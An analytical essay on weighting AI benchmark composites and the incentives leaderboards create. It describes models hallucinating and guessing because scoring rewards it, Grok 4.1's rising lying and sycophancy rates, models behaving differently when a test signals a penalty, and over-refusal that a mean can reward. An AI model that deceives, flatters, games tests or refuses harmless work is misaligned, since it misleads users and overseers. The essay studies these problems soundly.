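The weights in an average determine how much a gain on one score makes up for a loss on another. If honesty has a weight of 5% and coding 15%, a model can make up for losing 30 points on honesty by gaining 10 on coding. The OECD observes that designers usually think of weights as measures of importance, which is different. Whatever its weights, a weighted average is the wrong method for a designer who believes that no amount of coding skill makes up for dishonesty. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, lets high scores make up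 less for low ones. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

### Stated and effective weights

A benchmark affects a ranking only to the extent that models' scores on it differ. Suppose an index gives 50% each to two uncorrelated benchmarks, with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points. The first contributes 0.5² × 20² = 100 to the index's variance and the second contributes 0.5² × 5² = 6.25, so their effective weights are 94% and 6%. To equalise the effective weights, the designer would have to give the first benchmark 20% and the second 80%, or standardise both.

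When the parts of an index I are correlated, benchmark j's share of the variance is

$$\frac{w_j\,\text{Cov}(x_j, I)}{\text{Var}(I)}$$

where $w_j$ is its stated weight and $x_j$ its scores. If the two benchmarks above correlated at 0.8, the shares would be 82% and 18%. The second benchmark gains influence on paper, but much of what it contributes is variation that the first already covers.

*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on running an online shop, shows that a component's effective weight can be far smaller than its stated weight. Its score gives 70% to business results, 20% to reliability and 10% to continuity. The paper publishes seven models' scores under three weightings, which lets readers calculate the component scores. All seven models score about 1.0 on continuity, the maximum, so that component has practically no effect on the ranking.

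Standardising would give every part the same spread, but it isn't always an improvement. If all the models score between 97% and 99% on one test, the differences between them may be mostly noise, yet standardising would make that two-point range count as much as a 40-point range on another test.

Standardising also doesn't stop an index from counting general capability many times. An index might give equal weight to nine standardised benchmarks. Eight are capability tests that correlate 0.675 with each other, the average in the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues, and the ninth is an honesty test unrelated to them. The honesty test has a stated weight of 11% but accounts for only 2% of the variance in the index, because the other eight rise and fall together and their effects add up.

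The Open LLM Leaderboard counts BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro as two of its six separate tests, even though their rank correlation is 0.96, according to *BenchScope*. The paper measures redundancy with "effective dimensionality", $1/\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the share of variance along each principal component. Six components with equal shares of the variance would give a value of 6. On this leaderboard, the first component has 76% of the variance, and the effective dimensionality is 1.7.

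The OECD advises caution about the obvious remedy, which is to give correlated benchmarks less weight. In an index of countries' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88. They might be two measures of one thing, or two separate achievements that deserve full weight. The designer has to look at what each indicator measures, because the correlation could be high in either case.

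Averaging can also make safety tests look more like capability tests. Suppose five safety tests each correlate 0.4 with capability, the upper limit of what Ren and colleagues treat as low, and 0.2 with each other. Their average correlates 0.67 with capability, because capability is what the tests most share and averaging removes much of the rest. Designers should therefore compute the correlation again for the finished index, since checking each part separately can miss this increase.

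### The Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October 2026. The index gives 25% to each of four categories, and the firm divides each category's share among its benchmarks by judgement. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these weights:

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Private tasks or answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects with many files | 15% | Yes |
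| | AutomationBench-AA | Automating tasks in business software | 5% | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 15% | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks on the command line | 15% | No |
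| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, accuracy | Factual knowledge | 10% | Yes |
| | AA-Omniscience v1.1, non-hallucination | Not giving wrong answers | 5% | Yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Very hard academic questions | 10% | No |

The private rows add up to 60%. They made up 40% in version 4.2, double their share in version 4.1, and Artificial Analysis (2026) said the increase was meant to prevent gaming. This amounts to weighting benchmarks partly by how far their scores can be trusted, which the OECD lists as a legitimate basis for weights.

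Non-hallucination is the only part that measures reliability directly. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 60% to 20% would gain 2 index points, the same as if it raised its accuracy on those questions by 20 points or its FrontierCode score by about 13. Some other benchmarks measure reliability indirectly, through scoring rules that Artificial Analysis lists. An agent gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it violates a guardrail, and a code change in FrontierCode scores zero if it fails any essential check. Reliability therefore has a weight of somewhat more than 5%, but the table doesn't give enough information to calculate the exact figure.

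The four categories probably overlap more than their equal weights suggest. Models use tools in benchmarks that make up 70% of the index. The two Terminal-Bench tests belong to different categories but share a format, so a model that handles a command line well has an advantage in both. Artificial Analysis also scores AA-Briefcase with an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons and reaches 1812 for the top model. Combining this rating with percentages requires a conversion that determines how widely the scores spread, and therefore how much AA-Briefcase's stated 15% weight affects the index.

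Individual questions have very unequal weights too. CritPt's 40 questions share 10% of the index and AA-Omniscience's 3,000 share 15%, so one CritPt question counts 50 times as much. Small tests with large weights add noise. On Terminal-Bench-Science's 70 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of up to about 6 points from the choice of tasks alone, which adds 0.9 points of error to the index. Models attempt the same tasks, so comparisons between them are more precise than this, but Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra at launch (58 to 57) is far from certain.

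### How a new version changed the conclusion

Version 5 made models with downloadable weights look much worse. The best of them was 3 points behind the overall leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. Artificial Analysis describes open-weights models as falling "further behind in v5".

The benchmark scores show where the 12 points come from. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, scored 46:

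| Benchmark | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59 | 34 | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68 | 37 | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46 | 28 at most | 2.7 at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61 | 45 | 1.6 |

These four benchmarks make up half of the index's weight and account for at least 11 of the 12 points. All four were new or upgraded in version 5. The two models were almost level on the other half, and Kimi had the best score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

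Harder tests can widen every gap, which might explain some of the change. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 20 points to 29 between the two versions, and GPT-6.1 Sol's grew from 10 to 20. If the open-weights gap had grown in the same proportions, it would have gone from 3 points to between 4 and 6. The rest of the change must have another cause, most likely the new mix of tests.

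Kimi may be weaker at science and academic knowledge, which count for more or are harder to do well on in the new version. Its largest shortfalls were on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, neither of which Artificial Analysis lists as private, and it did relatively well on CritPt, which is private. These scores don't fit well with the explanation that models did worse on private tests because their developers had trained them on public questions.

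The size of the gap also depends on which models count as open. Kimi's developer had not yet released the model's weights when version 5 came out. The best model that people could download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

Artificial Analysis changed the composition of its index twice between early September and late October, which could make open-weights developers appear to have suddenly lost ground. Version 4.3 replaced a banking test and upgraded Terminal-Bench three days after version 4.2 came out. The OECD advises keeping weights fixed to follow change over time and revising them to identify current best practice, so one index can't do both. Artificial Analysis has in effect separated the two jobs by launching, alongside version 5, a Progress Index that follows capability over time on one continuous scale.

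### HELM Safety

Composites of safety tests raise the same problems, and their parts also often disagree. In *HELM Safety*, an early attempt at a standard suite, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford explained that each developer reported its own narrow selection of tests. Researchers had published 102 safety benchmarks since 2018, but developers had used only 12 of them on leading models by March 2024. The Stanford team chose five benchmarks to cover six kinds of risk and ran them all on 24 models.

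The five benchmarks are BBQ for social bias, SimpleSafetyTests for plainly harmful requests, HarmBench for jailbreaks, AnthropicRedTeam for attacks that people and models devised, and XSTest for harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. Four of the five cover violence and only two cover fraud, so weighting the benchmarks equally would not weight the risks equally. Weighting by question would be worse, because BBQ's 58,492 questions and AnthropicRedTeam's 38,961 attacks make up 99% of the total.

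The suite's effective weights have also shifted as models improved. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page, based on 81 models, now marks the test as saturated, and Stewart and colleagues found that three of the suite's refusal datasets do little to separate models. Suppose BBQ accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points, the other four tests each have one of 3 points, and none of the five correlate. BBQ would then account for 80% of the variance in an equally weighted average. Since BBQ accuracy ranks models much as reasoning benchmarks do, the average would have become largely a reasoning score without any change to its assigned weights.

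### The Safety Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines the firm's own versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA) with AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold up against common tricks. According to *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the score is a weighted mean of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. Refusals get more weight because the harms are so serious.

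The index's penalty for a model that refuses everything depends on the kind of mean as well as the weights. With an ordinary mean and 60% of the weight on refusing harmful requests, such a model would score 60, while one that refused half of the harmful requests and answered 70% of the harmless ones would score 58. With a geometric mean, the model that refuses everything would score zero because it answers no harmless requests.

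Extra weight on refusals also has a large effect on what the index measures. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the average of two refusal benchmarks correlated at about −0.74 with a test of answering harmless requests. With both parts standardised, the results for different weights are:

| Weight on refusing harmful requests | Index's correlation with refusing harmful requests | Index's correlation with answering harmless requests |
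|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 67% | 0.88 | −0.34 |

Raising one weight from 50% to 60% turns a measure of discernment into nearly a measure of strictness. *BenchScope* proves that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no weighted average of them with positive weights can correlate above $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$ with both. For r = −0.74 the limit is 0.36, so the equal weights in the first row are already the best compromise. The Safety Index may behave differently, because its harmless requests match its harmful ones by type of harm and its two rates may not have equal spreads, but anyone using it should still look at both rates.

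Leaving a harm out of an index gives it a weight of zero. Artificial Analysis and its industry partners drew up a taxonomy with five risk areas, but the first version of the Safety Index covers only parts of two, with harms such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. It also leaves deception and sycophancy for later versions.

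Including only harms that nearly everyone condemns makes the scores easier to defend. It probably also makes the index more coherent, since the studies described earlier found that models which refuse one kind of harmful request usually refuse others. It may also make the index more distinct from capability, because Desai and colleagues found that bias, ethics and privacy benchmarks correlated more with capability than with other safety concepts. But the index's name is much broader than its contents, and readers can learn little from it about whether a model is honest or keeps secrets.

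Artificial Analysis also doesn't test all the models under the same conditions. It tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weights models locally without any separate safety filter, to reproduce what a determined attacker would face. This fairly compares the danger from each product, but a proprietary model's high score may be partly due to a filter around the model.

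The launch article plots both the Safety Index and the refusal rate against the Intelligence Index. If the Safety Index rises with intelligence but the refusal rate doesn't, more capable models are probably better at recognising harmless requests. If both rise, developers of capable models may also be training them to refuse more. The launch covered 56 models. If they were independent, two unrelated scores would show a correlation between −0.26 and 0.26 in 95% of samples. The true range is wider because many of the models come from the same developers.

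### How much rankings change under other weights

Designers can test how much a composite ranking depends on its weights by recalculating it with different ones. *BenchScope* did this for 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found that the top model changed under 38% of random weightings. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

Smaller studies tend to report stable rankings. In *StoreBench*, doubling the weight on reliability from 20% to 40% swapped only the fifth and sixth models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests whether models change how certain they sound when asked, found that equal weights swapped only one pair of its eight models relative to the published ranking (a Kendall correlation of 0.929). Even so, the paper calls the order of its top three an artefact of the weights.

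Some of these checks are easier to pass than they look. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (2026) compares models at adding logging statements to code in several programming languages. It tried 512 combinations of weights, and in all of them the rankings for different languages had an average correlation of at least 0.90. But every combination kept the score's components in the same order of importance, so the paper didn't test that order, which critics would be most likely to dispute.

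Weights may also matter less than other choices. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, ranked the models in the same order under four weightings, one of which ignored two of the score's three parts. But which models came second to fourth depended on whether the average included sessions in which the behaviour of interest couldn't be measured. For composite indices that rank countries, the OECD recommends varying the choice of indicators, the scaling and the method of averaging along with the weights, and publishing a range of plausible ranks for each country.

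When a composite ranking barely changes under different weights, the reason is often that its parts are redundant. The reliability scores implied by *StoreBench*'s figures rank the seven models almost exactly as business results do, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so changing the balance between them could hardly change the order. Suppose the weights on an index's two standardised parts change from 60/40 to 40/60. If the parts correlate at 0.675, as typical capability benchmarks do, the two versions of the index correlate at 0.98. If the parts correlate at −0.74, as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones do, the two versions correlate at only 0.58. An index that combines distinct properties will therefore usually be more sensitive to its weights than one that measures capability several times, and its designer has to defend those weights on their merits.

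The OECD handbook also describes a way to test whether an index's correlation with an outside variable depends on the weights. The designer draws random weights, scales them to add up to 1, recalculates the index and its correlation with the outside variable, and repeats this 10,000 times. The handbook uses national income as the outside variable, but a general capability score would work just as well. If a safety index's correlation with capability stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 for nearly all the weights, its designer could call it distinct without defending any particular set. If the correlation ranged from −0.2 to 0.7, whether the index was distinct would depend on the weights chosen.

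## What leaderboards reward developers for

An index's weights also determine which improvements raise a model's rank the most, because improving a component raises the index by the gain in score times the component's weight. In the Intelligence Index, a developer can add one point by cutting a model's hallucination rate by 20 points or by raising its FrontierCode score by under 7 points, since FrontierCode has three times the weight. One point separated the top two models when version 5 of the index launched.

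The weights and test sizes in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* are enough to work out what one index point takes on other components:

| Component | Weight | Improvement worth one index point |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 6.7 points, or about 9 of 132 tasks |
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 10 points, or 4 of 40 problems |
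| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 10 points, or 300 of 3,000 questions |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 20 points, or 240 fewer wrong answers for a model that misses 1,200 |
| Anything outside the index, such as sycophancy | 0% | No improvement is enough |

The AA-Briefcase figure follows from Artificial Analysis's conversion formula, which subtracts 500 from the Elo rating and divides the result by 2,000. The firm reported that GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 85 Elo points on an earlier version of the test. Under the current formula, a lead of that size would add 0.6 points to a model's index score.

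Each improvement also takes effort. Training a model to decline 240 questions it would get wrong may take little, while getting it to solve nine more hard coding tasks may take months. Developers don't publish how much effort each improvement takes, so we can't tell from a leaderboard's weights alone which ones they will work on.

When two components of an index are similarly hard to improve, a modest difference in their weights can have a large effect on how developers divide their effort. If each score rises with the square root of the effort spent on it, a developer who wants the highest index will shift effort between the components until another hour on either would raise the index by the same amount. That happens when effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so a coding test weighted at 15% gets nine times as much effort as an honesty test weighted at 5%.

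### What happens to unmeasured work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment. One of their examples is the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills being tested and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. The employer pays α₁ for each unit of effort on the first task and α₂ for each unit on the second. An extra unit of effort is equally burdensome on either task, so the worker will do both only if α₁ and α₂ are equal. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any bonus for the first leads the worker to put no effort into the second.

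Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is better than any bonus if the unmeasured task is essential, assuming people will do some work without a bonus.

Some bonus makes sense when the tasks compete less directly. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, the best rate of pay is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the employer of another unit of each task, and $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much of the second task each extra unit of the first displaces. Suppose both tasks are worth 10 per unit. If a unit of coding work displaces half a unit of honesty work, coding should earn 5. If coding work makes honesty work easier, the ratio is negative and coding should earn more than 10. A capabilities correlation can't show which case applies, because it compares finished models and not the ways one developer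 could spend its budget.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of employee incentives shows why leaving honesty out of a prominent ranking can reduce the work developers do on it. A leaderboard operator has much less control than an employer, though, and developers also answer to customers and regulators, who may care about honesty even if the ranking doesn't measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. An operator could likewise add an honesty test or give less prominence to the ranking that lacks one.

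### Testing many versions and publishing one

The most detailed evidence of how developers respond to a leaderboard comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two models' replies. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for images.

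Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. In an experiment with models supplied by Cohere, the team entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The leaderboard's operator, now called Arena, replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and drop the lower one benefits from the noise. Each score had a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 21 points too high.

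Arena itself estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The two figures are compatible because more votes mean less noise. Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, so it's better to rely on the experiment.

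When the versions really differ, choosing the best one is harder to judge. Arena says a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the winning version is the one Arena's users prefer, and it may be no better at other work.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" provides some evidence that developers can raise the score a leaderboard rewards without improving a model much on other tasks. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena, but a correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained for one of the two.

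The dispute over who receives Arena's data is partly about what counts as an open model. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues estimate that fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with downloadable weights another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI received about 20% each.

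Arena has since accepted some of the criticism. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version, and it promises a public list of retired models. Developers can still test several versions and keep the results private, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of versions a developer can test at once, such as to three.

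Developers can also choose between model versions when they publish their own benchmark results. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the company's published Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

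### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary benchmarks encourage hallucination. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance on the other 40, and 68 on average if it guesses. Whenever a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, declining to answer is never the best choice.

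Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with no penalty for "I don't know." Suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 68 right, while another gets 60 right and says "I don't know" to the rest. The first model scores higher on accuracy, but a 50% threshold deducts 1 point per wrong answer, which lowers its score to 36 and leaves the second model's at 60. At a 90% threshold, the penalty is 9 points. The paper argues that established benchmarks should adopt this rule because a few separate hallucination tests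 can't outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

In the Intelligence Index, a separate test can have more influence than its weight suggests. A model might know half of the AA-Omniscience answers and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines the questions it doesn't know, its accuracy is 50% and its hallucination rate is 0%, which earns 10 index points. If it guesses, its accuracy rises to 60% but its hallucination rate rises to 100%, which earns 6. Guessing would have to raise the average score on the other 85% of the index by almost 5 points to make up the difference. That is conceivable on short-answer tests but unlikely on coding tasks, where a guess rarely passes.

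The model may also learn to behave differently on different tests. A developer could train it to admit ignorance when the instructions ask it to, as AA-Omniscience's instructions do, but it could still guess when nobody mentions a penalty, as in most ordinary conversations.

Kalai and colleagues prove what a model should do to get the highest score, but they report no experiment in which changing the grading rule led developers to train more cautious models. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI and may well know how much these scores matter in practice, but their claim that benchmarks keep hallucinations common is still an inference from the scoring incentive.

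### Three motives for safetywashing

In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues name three reasons why people present gains in capability as gains in safety:

- **Association.** People assume that work by a safety team or a well-known safety researcher is about safety.
- **Public relations.** Companies report safety scores that rise with capability in order to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.
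- **Grant applications.** Researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to funders.

The study measures none of these. The closest it comes to evidence for association is its account of scalable oversight, a term that Ren and colleagues say researchers increasingly use for feedback on a model's reasoning steps and for improving its mathematics. They cite two examples but don't count how often this happens. They give no example for grant applications. A direct test of association would be to remove the authors' names from papers and see whether readers still classed the papers as safety research.

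The public relations explanation has slightly better support. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind used BBQ questions with a clear context as a safety measure, although the benchmark's designers had included them as a comparison for the ambiguous ones. Accuracy on the clear questions correlates closely with capability, yet Desai and colleagues found that developers still often report BBQ accuracy alone. These findings show that companies cite capability-linked scores as safety results, but not why. They may be copying what other developers report.

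xAI's release of Grok 4.1 in November 2025 is a different sort of case. According to heise online's *Grok 4.1 aims to be more emotional, creative, and factually accurate*, training had focused on style, personality and helpfulness as well as alignment. The new model ranked first on Chatbot Arena, where Grok 4 had been 33rd.

Grok 4.1 scored worse on honesty than Grok 4. On the MASK benchmark, the share of answers that were lies rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to 0.49 for Grok 4.1 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.46 without it, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. Sycophancy rose from 0.07 to 0.19 with reasoning and, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please*, to 0.23 without it.

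This is what the multitask model predicts when users' votes matter more to a developer than honesty scores, but one release can't establish the cause. Sycophancy tends to increase with capability anyway. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also says the company trained the model to be honest, which reduced deception. The training could have had that effect even though the rate rose between versions, since the rate might have risen further without it.

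xAI also published the worse figures itself, which is the opposite of safetywashing. There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a developer changing its training because a particular safety score had become prominent. xAI's honesty training comes closest, but the company doesn't say that MASK prompted it.

### Countermeasures

Private test sets stop developers from training on the exact questions. Artificial Analysis raised the private share of its Decision Index, which ranks the decision models described earlier, from 25% to 45% in November 2026. It also began wording the "I don't know" option in ten different ways, so a model can't do well just by learning one phrase.

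Keeping test questions private is less effective at preventing developers from training models on similar tasks. The firm publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase, which developers could use to write such tasks. Testing a proprietary model through its developer's service also sends the questions to that developer. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models on Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive.

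Outsiders also can't check private questions for errors or bias. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of relying on evaluators who hide parts of their process. The evaluator's financial ties matter more when the questions are private. For example, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* discloses that Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur, is an investor in Artificial Analysis.

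Retiring saturated tests removes the reward for gaining the last few points, which may be worth very little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of widely used benchmarks that found the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model can get the point only by giving the same wrong answer, which is easiest if it saw that answer in training.

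But retiring a safety test also removes the penalty for getting worse at it. Artificial Analysis dropped WildGuardTest, a test of recognising harmful content, from the Decision Index because models had saturated it. WildGuardTest had apparently carried a weight of 25%, since the three tests that remained had each carried 25%. An operator could instead keep such a test as a minimum standard for every ranked model.

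Separate safety columns prevent a high coding score from hiding a low honesty score. Journalists noticed the decline in Grok 4.1 because xAI had reported honesty and sycophancy separately, which suggests that separate columns can also put some pressure on developers. But a separate column has little effect on a developer's choices if most readers look only at the main ranking.

Developers have a stronger incentive to improve safety when it is a condition for earning other points, as in AutomationBench's guardrail rule. Artificial Analysis has a similar rule for Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, where any material hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its objectives on average and violates a guardrail in 20% of tasks, whatever their difficulty. Under this kind of rule, its score is 56, and eliminating the violations would add 14 points. If guardrails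 were a separate component with 10% of the weight, the same improvement would add only 2 points.

However, the combined score no longer measures safety separately. A perfectly safe agent that completes 56% of its objectives also scores 56. An evaluator who wants both the incentive and a separate measure of safety has to publish the violation rate too.

Publishing capabilities correlations makes it harder to present an ordinary capability gain as a safety gain. If a new model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on a safety test, and the trend across other models predicts a rise of 8 points from capability alone, the developer can reasonably claim only about 2 points as a safety gain. Publishing the correlation doesn't change the test's weight in any index, so it affects what developers can claim more than what they work on.

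It also depends on people using the information, and developers cited the wrong part of BBQ despite its designers' advice. A leaderboard operator could print each model's actual safety score next to the score expected from its capability, so that developers couldn't leave the comparison out.
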